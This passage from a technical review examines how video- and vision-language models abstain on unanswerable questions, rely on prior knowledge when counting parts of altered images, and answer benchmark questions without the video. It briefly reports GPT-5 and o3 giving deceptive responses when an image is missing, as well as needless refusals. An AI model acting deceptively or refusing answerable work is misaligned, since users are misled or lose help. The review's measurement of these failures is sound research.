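| VideoChat2 | DPO | 71% | 9% |
| VLM-RLAIF | Fine-tuning | 67% | 10% |
| VLM-RLAIF | DPO | 64% | 8% |

DPO caught slightly fewer unanswerable questions but caused far fewer needless refusals. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. Half the questions in this evaluation were unanswerable, probably a much larger share than in normal use, so the training looks better here than it would in practice.

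Before training, VLM-RLAIF answered about half of the answerable questions correctly. With DPO, it loses 8% of those correct answers, or about 4 per 100 answerable questions, but the training prevents 64 wrong answers per 100 unanswerable ones. If losing a correct answer is as bad as giving a wrong one, a rough calculation shows that the training helps overall once more than about 6% of questions are unanswerable. For Video-LLaVA with fine-tuning, the threshold is about 27%.

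The models also learned something about the style of the artificial questions. When people wrote 100 unanswerable questions about videos from another collection, the share that the models newly declined fell by about a third, to between 40% and 45%. Nearly all the unanswerable training questions rest on a false premise. The evaluation doesn't show whether a model trained this way would decline a question without one, such as a question about a climber's rope that is just out of frame.

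OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training for a more basic case, in which the image is missing. OpenAI removed images and other essential content from users' requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. It then removed every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. GPT-5 Thinking gave deceptive responses to 9% of the questions, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3.

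That is a large improvement in a situation very close to what the model was trained on. On AbstentionBench, which contains written questions with missing details, false premises or no possible answer, GPT-5 Thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. Neither figure counts needless refusals. OpenAI later tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for the same types of deceptive behaviour, so it evidently didn't consider the problem solved.

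The 9% is also far below the average of over 60% that Asadi and colleagues found for missing images. But they tested many models on a wide range of subjects, and the prompts differed too, so two tests of missing images can give very different rates for the same model.

A missing video also differs from a black one as input. If a user forgets to attach a video, the model receives no visual tokens, which is easy to detect. A black video supplies the usual number of tokens, and the model has to recognise that they contain nothing useful. OpenAI's training may help with missing input without helping much with black videos.

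Giving a model an explicit option to decline sometimes gets it to do so without extra training. In REVEAL's cross-frame test, black strips cover most of every frame, and the visible parts change from frame to frame. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose an answer to questions about actions and their timing, it got 40% right. With "cannot determine" among the options, it got 8%, presumably because it often chose that option. REVEAL counts this as failure because the frames together show the whole scene. But the masked videos run at 96 frames per second and Gemini processed 24, so it may not have received enough of the scene to answer, and declining may have been reasonable.

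On the same videos without the strips, the option lowered Gemini's score from 80% to 74%, and from 83% to 82% on questions about what is where, so Gemini probably refused needlessly only a few times. Yet it almost never declined to answer when the cooking videos were black. This may be because the cooking questions offered a textbook answer that it could give instead of reporting that there was nothing to see.

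## Five-legged dogs: pictures that contradict common knowledge

A model that gives the usual order of steps for a rearranged cooking video may have ignored the video or failed to follow it. A still picture makes the second explanation less likely, because all the evidence is in one image and the answer doesn't depend on frame sampling or the order of events. Asked how many legs a dog in a photograph has, a model can count them or answer from the prior knowledge that dogs have four. Both methods give the same answer on an ordinary photograph, but on a counterfactual image of a dog with five legs, only counting gives the right answer.

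An answer of "four" for a five-legged dog doesn't prove that a model relied on prior knowledge, because it could also have overlooked a leg. Researchers therefore look at all the wrong answers together, because poor counting alone should also produce some threes and sixes.

The method works for other properties too. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks either what colour the object is or what colour it usually is. For the strawberry, a good model answers "blue" to the first question and "red" to the second.

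### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, made their animal pictures in four steps.

1. OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated a side view of each.
3. The same model added one leg, with four separate attempts per animal.
4. The researchers inspected the results and kept one picture per animal, if it clearly showed three legs on a bird or five on a mammal.

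This left 23 birds and 68 mammals. Each of the 91 pictures came in three sizes, which makes 273 images. The questions were neutral: "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal."

The researchers altered six other kinds of picture and tested five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures. The table gives their average results on the test images, as shares of all answers.

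| Pictures | Correct | Expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos, such as Adidas with four stripes | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags with one star or stripe too many or too few | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi positions with a piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards with a row or column too many or too few | 2.3% | 93.5% |
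| Optical illusions, half of them altered | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

About 96% of the models' wrong answers about animals gave the usual number of legs. Across all seven kinds of picture, the models were right 17% of the time, and about 91% of their wrong answers matched common knowledge.

The last two rows measure something slightly different. The illusion questions allow only "yes" or "no", and the 49.1% includes wrong answers about unaltered illusions. The researchers invented the grids, so a model's expectation comes from the neighbouring cells, not from prior knowledge of how the grids usually look.

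These scores are out of date, and newer models improved unevenly even in 2025. GPT-5 counted 84.7% of the altered chess positions correctly but only 4.8% of the altered animals.

The animal test also has a weakness, because every animal gained exactly one leg. A model that overlooks a leg therefore gives the same answer as one that recites the usual number. A follow-up experiment by Vo and colleagues suggests that this matters. They showed o4-mini a normal animal and a five-legged one, both correctly labelled, and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of usual answers fell from 97% to 13%, but only 8% of the answers were correct. The other 79% were different wrong answers, so the model still couldn't count the legs even when it didn't give the usual number.

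GPT-4.1 did much better with the same help, rising from 9.5% to 60.8%. It may have been able to count the legs all along, but it could also have guessed "five" because the example had five legs.

### Correct, biased and other errors

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used more varied changes, including a giraffe with five heads, a gecko with one leg and a car with six wheels. The benchmark has 554 pairs of pictures, and the two pictures in each pair differ only in the number of one part. Most of the numbers are small, so that counting itself should be easy.

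An answer about an altered picture is *correct* if it matches the picture, *biased* if it matches the usual number, and an *other error* if it matches neither. Across 16 models, 49.5% of these answers were correct, 39.1% were biased and 11.4% were other errors. On the normal pictures, the models were right 91.6% of the time.

The usual number made up 77% of the wrong answers, compared with about 33% if the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options. The options didn't cause this pattern, since it also appeared when the models had to supply a number themselves. In that case, 46.8% of answers were correct and 39.3% were biased.

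The models include Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, and GPT-5.6 Luna, from July. Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on the altered pictures, where GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below the best open model. Good results on normal pictures evidently do not reliably predict how a model handles altered ones.

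Alzahrani and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning for this comparison, so the commercial models may do better in normal use. Turning it on raised the scores of four open models by an average of 3.8 points.

Accuracy on altered pictures ranged from 20% for bugs and 29% for mythical creatures to 78% for flags and food and 82% for housing. The models gave the usual number for 73% of the bugs and 9% of the houses. This is roughly the pattern to expect if strong expectations cause the errors, since a spider always has eight legs but a cottage can have any number of chimneys. But bugs also have more parts to count, and accuracy fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

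Accuracy on altered flags depends heavily on the edit. The 2025 benchmark typically added a star or stripe to a flag that already had several, or removed one, and models got 9% right. One of the flags in *CounterCount* is Japan's with a second red circle, which is much easier to notice. The newer models probably also account for some of the difference in accuracy.

Missing parts misled the models more often than added ones. The models gave the usual number for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed and 22–36% of pictures with parts added. A missing leg leaves only a gap, which a model can easily fill from prior knowledge, while an extra tail is visible in the picture.

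### Whether the word or the picture triggers the expectation

When a question asks how many legs "this parrot" has, the word "parrot" alone might prompt a model to answer two. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced such names with general terms like "this animal". Accuracy and bias hardly changed, so recognising the parrot in the picture seems to be enough to prompt the usual answer.

Two experiments support this by making the subject harder to recognise. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points and the share of biased answers fell by 4.8 points. Vo and colleagues removed or changed the backgrounds, and cropped the animal pictures to the legs. Average accuracy over their seven kinds of picture rose from 17% to 38%, and biased answers fell from 76% to 35%. Cropping also makes the legs easier to find, so a weaker expectation may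 not explain all of that gain.

Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the knowledge must come from the visual side, but this doesn't follow, because what triggers an expectation can differ from where the model learned it. The model may use the picture only to recognize a parrot, while its language model supplies "two legs" from the text it was trained on.

Vo and colleagues also found that adding names to their neutral questions lowered two models' accuracy by 4.75 points on average. Accuracy on chess pieces fell from 26.6% to 9.0%. Accuracy on animals didn't change, but it was already below 0.1% and could hardly fall further. A name apparently has more effect when the picture hasn't already fully triggered the expectation.

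A text-only test would miss an expectation that the picture triggers, as with the frame that suggests a Hindu wedding. The words "this animal" don't indicate whether the animal normally has two legs or four.

### Whether the pictures are too strange to read

People have little trouble with these pictures, which suggests that the models don't fail because the pictures are unnatural or the extra leg is hard to make out. Vo and colleagues showed their animal pictures to 78 participants, who got 93.75% of the altered ones right after two seconds of viewing and 50% after a fifth of a second. In *CounterCount*, people were right about 97.5% of altered pictures and 98.9% of normal ones.

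Those comparisons favour people somewhat. Half the pictures shown to each of the 78 participants were altered, so they soon had reason to look carefully. The *CounterCount* figures are majority votes of 25 people who had first passed a trial in which six of ten pictures were altered. But telling the models that some pictures were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw raised their accuracy to just 53.8%, still below that of people.

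Other controls deal with the pictures themselves:

- **Size.** Tripling the width and height raised average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3% in the 2025 benchmark.
- **The image generator.** Google's and OpenAI's models did badly on pictures from both companies' generators. The normal pictures in *CounterCount* also came from a generator, and models handled those well.
- **Legibility to a machine.** Moondream-2B, a small model that counts by pointing at each object, got 74% of the altered animals right, against 2% for the five large models.

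Vo and colleagues also trained a probe on the vision encoder of a small LLaVA-OneVision model. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy. The full model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged ones, although a probe on the last layer of its language model was still right 89.1% of the time. Most of the information about leg count was still present in that layer, unlike information about the direction of time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

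The researchers conclude that memorised knowledge overrides what the encoder detects, but their own control weakens that conclusion a little. The model was right only 65.5% of the time when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, a task where prior knowledge favours neither answer, while the probes were almost perfect. Some of the model's trouble must therefore lie in turning what it has encoded into a number. The probe may also have detected traces of the editing rather than the number of legs.

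*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models can read the pictures. The researchers put solved examples, both normal and altered, in the prompt without changing the model. The tasks covered leg counts, animal colours, traffic sign shapes, the direction an object faces and the relative positions of objects. The normal pictures came from the same image generator and passed the same checks as the altered ones.

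With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on normal ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on normal ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, scores should have risen on both kinds of picture, although those on normal pictures were already near their maximum. So few examples also can't give a model much new visual ability, so the larger models could evidently already perceive a good deal that they weren't using.

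The results for leg counting are less clear. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on altered animals but lost 7 points on normal ones. The examples may have made it more likely to give unusual numbers as well as to use the image.

### What carries over to video

The three-way sorting would work for any video in which the usual answer differs from the visible one. Before Tong and colleagues made their impossible videos, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *VideoHallu*, using the mistakes of video generators. They asked Google's Veo 2 for a clip of a falling feather and a falling rock, and in the clip it generated, the rock does not land first. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL all answered that the rock landed first, and gave the same answer without the video. The best model at the time got 51.4% right on the whole benchmark.

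The feather clip is a single example, and it is harder to interpret than a picture of a dog. A model has to track two objects across several frames, so it has more chances to misperceive the event and rely on prior knowledge about rocks instead.

A paired design like that of *CounterCount* would help. *CounterVid* (2026) generates videos that keep the scene and change only the action, but uses them for training rather than diagnosis. Part of the training teaches a model, given a question and answer, to prefer the video that supports the answer. *Taming Hallucinations* (2025) also generates counterfactual videos automatically for training.

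A model that scores well on such tests might still miss anomalies in ordinary viewing, because a question about legs directs it to the part that changed. According to *FADE* (2026), little research has explored whether models can find anomalies in a video without such guidance.

The biggest difference from the video problem is that an altered picture contains the evidence. The model should give the number shown in the picture, whereas a model asked about a rope that is out of shot should abstain. Pictures with missing parts are closest to the video problem, because the model must not assume that the missing parts are there. But a gecko with one leg is still fully visible, so the model can answer "one" from the picture.

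A model could therefore count every leg correctly and still name a rope it was never shown. A researcher could test for that error with the same animals by cropping each picture above the legs and asking the same question. The right answer would then be that the legs aren't visible.

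## Video-MME and MMVU answered without the video

Prior knowledge raises a model's score on most video benchmarks because the usual answer is often right, whereas on a picture of a five-legged dog it is wrong. Researchers noticed this before today's video-language models existed. In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the questions and options of two datasets, without video or subtitles. It then correctly answered 37.3% of new questions on MovieQA, which covers films, and 48.9% on TVQA, which covers six television series. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20%.

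The options alone gave away most of this. When the researchers removed the questions as well, RoBERTa still scored 34.2% and 46.6%.

### Habits of question writers and knowledge of the world

A model can pick the right option without the video for two reasons. The question writer may have a habit that marks the correct option, such as making it the longest, or the answer may be what usually happens, as with the rope on the cliff. Both raise a text-only score, but only the second is prior knowledge about the world.

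TVQA records who wrote each question, which let Yang and colleagues look for each writer's habits. For each of ten writers, they trained a model on 1,980 of that writer's questions and tested it on another 220. Accuracy ranged from 24.6% for one writer to 90.0% for another.

They also trained models on nine of the writers and tested them on the tenth. The ten results averaged about 42%, compared with 50.6% for a model trained on all ten writers. Familiarity with a particular writer therefore added roughly 8 points. The other 22 points above chance came from something that carries over between writers, which could be knowledge of the world or habits that many writers share.

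The model trained on TVQA scored 33.5% on MovieQA, and the one trained on MovieQA scored 31.2% on TVQA. Both scores are well above the 20% expected by chance, so part of what the models learned evidently transfers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the biases don't transfer, because models scored higher on the dataset they were trained on. In both datasets, "why" questions were easier to guess than "who" questions, perhaps because longer, more complicated answers contain more clues.

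Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two ways a model can answer questions in current benchmarks without the video. It can use general knowledge to answer "How tall is the refrigerator?", since most refrigerators are about the same height. It can also use patterns in the test itself, such as "2" being the answer to over half the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark about the layout of rooms.

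To measure such patterns, they split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them and test it on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested every part. On VSI-Bench, the training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. On Video-MME, a popular general benchmark, it added only about 4 points, from 29.2 to 33.4. Yet GPT-4o answered 46.6% of the Video-MME questions correctly without the video or this training.

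GPT-4o's success on Video-MME therefore comes mostly from what it had already learned. This includes more than knowledge of the world, because a model that has read thousands of tests also learns how people tend to write wrong options. A stronger model might also find patterns in Video-MME that GPT-4o missed.

Both sources can be very strong. On *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B, without seeing a frame, correctly answered every question about what a caregiver should do in principle, because medical knowledge was enough. It also got 94% on questions about a person's attributes, whose wording names the attribute. For the four models with the best text-only scores, adding frames changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +0.3 points. The researchers behind *Video-Index*, the benchmark assembled from existing ones, found similarly extreme cases on 4 of 98 benchmarks, where a model without the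 video outscored their reference model with it.

### Text-only scores on three benchmarks

The cliff question comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, who ran text-only tests on Video-MME and two benchmarks of specialist knowledge, VideoMMMU and the multiple-choice part of MMVU. They asked the models to choose the most likely answer using knowledge and common sense. The study appeared in April 2026, so later models may score higher.

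| Model, without video | Video-MME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.2% | 29.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.0% | 37.9% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

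GPT-4o's 47.0% on Video-MME is close to the 46.6% that Brown and colleagues measured. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that can't process images, scores 45.0% on Video-MME, which is higher than the 39.9% that the older Video-LLaVA scores with the video.

Both benchmarks had safeguards against this. For *MMVU*, experts wrote wrong options that reflect common misconceptions, and a reviewer checked that each question required the video. The checks led to 523 revisions, and the team dropped 72 of those questions. Reviewers may have missed so many questions answerable without the video partly because they didn't remember the facts that give the answers away. In a separate trial of 120 questions, people who had the video but no reference works averaged 49.7%, compared with 86.8% when they could look things up.

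Video-MME reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 15% without the video, and took this as evidence that the questions depend on the footage. But random guessing would score 25%, so a result below 15% suggests that the model often wasn't answering. Zhang and colleagues found that it tended to refuse when it had no video. When they told it to make its best guess and not to refuse, it scored 41.4%.

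### Correcting for lucky guesses

Zhang and colleagues summarise their results by saying that 40–60% of the questions in popular benchmarks can be answered from text alone. An earlier draft gave a range of 30–50%. Both ranges include questions answered correctly by lucky guesses.

A standard correction removes the luck. Suppose a model can work out the answer to a share *a* of the questions from the text, and guesses at random among K options on the rest. Its expected accuracy *p* is then

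p = a + (1 − a) / K

which gives

a = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Without the video, GPT-5 scored 48.2% on Video-MME, where every question has four options. Correcting for guessing gives (48.2 − 25) / 75 = 0.31, so GPT-5 could work out about 31% of the answers. It guessed on the other 69% and was right about a quarter of the time, which added the remaining 17 points.

Corrected using each benchmark's own chance rate, GPT-5's figures are 31% for Video-MME, 35% for VideoMMMU and 47% for MMVU, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's are 44%, 57% and 54%. Across the seven commercial models in the main comparison, the corrected figures range from 27% to 57%. These shares are still large, but the claim that more than half the questions need no video holds for Gemini 3.1 Pro only on VideoMMMU and MMVU.

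The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea, which is seldom true of real questions. Suppose a model could rule out two of the four options on every question but could never choose between the other two. It would score 50%, and the formula would imply that it could answer a third of the questions, although it couldn't answer any without guessing. The formula can also underestimate what a model can answer. If the usual answer is wrong for some questions, a model that picks it does worse on them than random guessing would, which lowers the estimate.

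For some of these questions, "answerable" also means only that the text makes the correct option likely. If a question asks what a cat is doing and one option is that it is grooming itself, a model may well choose correctly from the text, but someone who wants to know what the cat did still needs the video.

### Four kinds of question that text can answer

Zhang and colleagues take the questions that a model answered correctly from text alone and sort them into four kinds. Their examples come from the training set Video-R1-260K and from Video-MME.

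| Kind | Training example | Video-MME example |
|---|---|---|
| Cues in the wording | A cookie "becomes more colorful" after someone decorates it | One option places something on the back of a Spider-Man with four robotic arms, while others name ordinary places |
| External knowledge | A person descending a cliff relies on a rope | The item missing from a makeup bag is a sleep mask, not lip balm or a sponge |
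| Elimination | Someone pours cooking oil into the wok, not into the sink or onto the floor | Someone hits a car with a hammer to show that it is solid, and the other purposes are implausible |
| Imagined content | The cat is grooming itself | The man is angry because the woman called him "moonpie" |

With GPT-5-mini as the model, the four kinds together make up 45% of Video-MME, 38% of VideoMMMU and 53% of MMVU. External knowledge is the largest kind in VideoMMMU and MMVU, which fits their specialist subjects.

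These totals equal GPT-5-mini's text-only accuracy, so every correct answer received a label, including lucky guesses. Correcting for guessing suggests that GPT-5-mini could work out only about 27% of the Video-MME answers. The other 18 percentage points, or about 40% of the labeled questions, may have been luck. A model asked to explain a lucky answer can nearly always give a plausible reason for it.

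The kinds also overlap. Eliminating the floor and choosing the wok takes some knowledge of how people cook, and imagining a grooming cat takes knowledge of cats.

Still, distinguishing the kinds helps a question writer decide what to change. The writer could fix the cooking question with better wrong options, such as a saucepan, a frying pan and a mixing bowl instead of the sink and the floor. New options won't help the cliff question much as long as the video shows the climber on a rope. The writer would have to ask about something less predictable, such as the colour of the rope, or find a video of someone climbing down a ladder.

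### Whether newer models see better

Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, text-only accuracy rose by 4.9 points on Video-MME, 8.4 on VideoMMMU and 2.8 on MMVU. Larger models also did better without video than smaller ones from the same family. But visual gain often stayed flat or fell. Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent progress in video understanding is progress in language.

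They also attribute most of the models' performance to language rather than to the video. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 64 frames show how much this depends on the treatment of chance:

| Source of the score | Video-MME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| Text, beyond guessing | 14.2 | 20.0 | 28.8 |
| Visual gain | 23.1 | 16.8 | 14.0 |
| Total accuracy | 62.3 | 46.6 | 62.6 |

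The text accounts for most of the score on all three benchmarks if its share includes points from guessing. Without those points, the video contributes more than the text on Video-MME and about half as much as the text on MMVU.

A flat visual gain is also weak evidence that models' vision has stopped improving. As text-only accuracy rises, fewer questions remain for the video to help with. Suppose an older model scores 40% without the video and 70% with it, while a newer one scores 60% and 82%. Visual gain has fallen from 30 points to 22. But the gain is half of what the older model missed without the video (30 of 60 points) and slightly more than half of what the newer model missed (22 of 40), and the questions that the newer model can't answer from text may well be harder.

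Text-only scores may have risen because newer models reason better about the options, or because the public benchmark questions appeared in their training data. Zhang and colleagues mention such contamination as a possible contributor. In either case, a higher Video-MME score can't be taken as a sign of better vision without a text-only score for comparison.

### Training on questions that text can't answer

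The same weakness affects training data. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 81,361 of the 263,071 questions in Video-R1-260K without any images or video. To address this, Zhang and colleagues drop those questions and train on the remaining 181,710, a method they call VidGround. Despite its name, Video-R1-260K includes more questions about pictures than about videos.

They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better ones more likely. For each question, the model writes eight answers, each of which receives a reward *r*, mainly for being correct. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

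advantage = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of the eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correct answers get an advantage of about 0.6 and the wrong ones about −1.7.

This calculation does not reward the model for looking at the video. When a question can be answered from its text, the model can reach the six correct answers by eliminating implausible options, and training then strengthens elimination rather than use of the video. If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

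Brown and colleagues saw a similar effect with ordinary supervised training. They trained a video-language model on 10,000 questions written from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Much of what the model learned therefore didn't depend on the video.

The next table gives average accuracy on the three benchmarks. The questions that "need the video" are those that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer from text.

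| Questions and model | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: before this training | 54.6% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| All: trained on the full data | 52.0% | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| All: VidGround | 56.8% | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Need the video: before this training | 42.9% | 44.4% | 46.3% |
| Need the video: trained on the full data | 41.7% | 43.1% | 42.9% |
| Need the video: VidGround | 45.2% | 47.6% | 47.9% |

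VidGround scores 4.6 to 6.2 points higher than the model trained on the full data on all questions, and 3.5 to 5.0 points higher on those that need the video. It scores only 2.2 to 2.4 and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher, respectively, than the model before this training. The headline gain of 6.2 points therefore combines a 2.3-point improvement from VidGround with a 3.9-point drop in the model trained on the full data.

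The unfiltered questions may not have caused that loss. The "full data" model is Video-R1, which another team built and first put through supervised training on written reasoning. VidGround starts directly from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Supervised training alone appears to lower scores substantially. With 16 frames, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 60.5% on MMVU before supervised training and 51.3% after it. Video-R1 scored 54.5%, and VidGround scored 64.2%. This gap of nearly 10 points accounts for most of VidGround's average lead at 16 frames, since the gaps on the other two benchmarks are under 3 points.

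A fairer test would apply the same method to the same starting model twice, once with the filtered questions and once with a random selection of the same size. Brown and colleagues used random removal as a control when they filtered benchmarks, and it would work just as well here.

The gains over the original model are more trustworthy, but they don't clearly show better use of video. With 64 frames, accuracy rose by 2.3 points on all questions and by 1.6 on those that need the video, so it apparently rose more on the questions that can be answered from text alone. The model may have become better at reasoning about questions in general. Testing it on text alone before and after training would help to settle this.

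TW-GRPO, a method that gives more weight to the informative words in an answer, scored slightly higher than VidGround with 64 frames on questions that need the video (48.2% against 47.9%). The earlier draft included a fourth benchmark, VideoTT, which the April version omits. On VideoTT, the filtered data brought no advantage over Video-R1 (37.9% against 38.0%).

### What the filter discards by luck

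GPT-5-mini answered each training question once, so a lucky guess was enough to remove a question that needs the video. If every question had four options, correcting for guessing would imply that GPT-5-mini could work out only 8% of the answers without the video, and that about three-quarters of the 81,361 removals, or some 60,000 questions, were lucky guesses. The true number is lower because some questions have no options and are much harder to guess.

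Zhang and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-VL-7B also failed on 85% of the questions that the filter kept. That is only about 10 percentage points more than if the filter had kept questions at random, since the model failed on 75.5% of the whole dataset.

Repeating a question makes luck easier to detect, depending on how the researchers count. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 74.5% of the video questions correctly at least once in ten text-only attempts. This says little about how many it could work out, since a random guesser with four options would manage it for

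1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

of questions. It answered 7.1% correctly all ten times, which random guessing would almost never achieve. Even that could include some luck, because a model that always prefers option B will be right every time the answer happens to be B.

Changing the order of the options exposes such a preference. Zhang and colleagues tried this in a stricter filter, which dropped a question if at least two of three models could answer it from text. It kept 160,837 questions. The model trained on them scored 57.0% with 16 frames and 58.9% with 32, about the same as VidGround's 56.8% and 58.5%.

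Removing some questions because of lucky guesses probably did little harm to the training, which needed only a small fraction of the 181,710 available. Training ran for 700 steps on eight processors with a batch size of one on each, so it used at most about 5,600 questions.

A benchmark has fewer questions to lose, so its designers have more reason to avoid removing questions that models answered correctly by luck. SOMA's filter dropped a question if two of four models answered it correctly, which random guessers would do 26% of the time. *Kairos* (2026) requires three of five models, which lowers that rate to about 10%. *CapMem* (2026) requires three of four, which would lower it to about 5% with four options. These rates assume that the models guess independently. Models with similar training often share the same biases, so they will agree by chance more often than these rates suggest.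 Even so, *Kairos* removed 19,430 of its 25,707 questions, and luck can't explain most of those removals.

Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, object to filtering questions only by whether a model answers them correctly from the text alone. A model may pick the right option from the text with little confidence and become confident only after processing the video. Their filter also measures how much the video raises the probability of the correct answer. On MM-AU, a benchmark about traffic accidents, it kept 836 of 2,453 questions, and the visual gain of a model not used in the filtering rose from −0.2 to 7.4 points.

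The objection is reasonable, but their comparison doesn't show that a simple filter does worse. They report a visual gain of −19.9 points for a filter that drops every question a model answers correctly without the video. But they also report accuracies of 23.5% with the video and about 15% without it for the same questions, which imply a gain of 8.6 points.

The 15% is below the 20% that random guessing would score on MM-AU. As with SOMA's filter, the obvious option is often wrong on the questions that remain. A model trained on these questions could learn to avoid the obvious option, which is another way to answer without watching the video. VidGround doesn't seem to have learned to do this, because its accuracy also improved on the questions where the obvious option is usually correct.

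## Language Prior Bias: scoring how far text drove a single answer

VidGround's filter removes questions that a model can answer from text, but a model can still answer the remaining questions from expectation. Detecting this requires a score for each answer. In November 2026, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple proposed one called Language Prior Bias (LPB) in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*. Their method divides each prediction among the words of the question and the parts of the picture, then determines whether each word or part pulled the model towards the answer it would give from text alone.

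All their tests use still images. They expect the method to carry over to video but haven't tried it.

### Words and image patches as players

The method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose the players join a game one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the payout when it joins. That change can depend on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

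φ_i = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where φ_i is the value of player i, N is the number of players, S is a group that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the payout that S would get on its own. The sum runs over all such groups. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

In LPB, the players are the tokens of the question and square blocks of the image, about 25 in all for a typical question. The payout is

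v(S) = KL(p_LM ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_LM ‖ p_S)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in REVEAL. The probabilities that the model gives to the answer options are p_LM from the text alone, p_∅ with no players at all (only the fixed instructions), and p_S with only the players in S. If v(S) is positive, the group brings the model closer to its text-only answer. If it is negative, the group moves the model away. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so the score works on questions without an answer key.

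Suppose the made-up left-handed cook is now in a photograph, and the two players are the question and the photograph. The question is still which hand is stirring. The model gives "right" a probability of 90% from the question alone, 50% from the photograph alone, 50% with neither and 10% with both. The payouts are then 0.37 for the question alone, 0 for the photograph alone and −1.39 for both. The question adds 0.37 if it joins first and −1.39 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.51. The photograph adds 0 if it joins first and −1.76 if it joins second, so its value is −0.88.

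The question has a negative value here even though, on its own, it favours "right". The photograph can change the answer only when the model also has the question, so the effect is split between the two. A negative value for a word therefore doesn't mean that the word on its own made the expected answer less likely.

### The LPB formula and its limits

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues average the values of the words and of the image blocks separately, then combine the two averages:

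LPB = φ_text − [softplus(−φ_image) − ln 2]

where φ_text is the mean value of the words, φ_image is the mean value of the image blocks, and softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z), a smooth curve that stays near zero for very negative z and approaches z when z is large. Subtracting ln 2, about 0.69, makes the image term zero when φ_image is zero. A high LPB means that the model stayed close to its text-only answer.

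Suppose φ_text is 0.10. If φ_image is −0.5, the image pulled the model away from its text-only answer, and LPB is 0.10 − (0.974 − 0.693), or about −0.18. If φ_image is +0.5, LPB is 0.10 − (0.474 − 0.693), or about 0.32.

The researchers intended an image to lower the score when it overrides the expectation and to have no effect otherwise. They write that LPB approaches φ_text + φ_image when φ_image is very negative, and φ_text when φ_image is zero or positive. Both limits are about 0.69 too low, because the subtracted ln 2 remains when φ_image is far from zero.

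| φ_image | LPB as described | LPB from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −4.90 | −4.21 |
| −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.18 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| +0.5 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| +5 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

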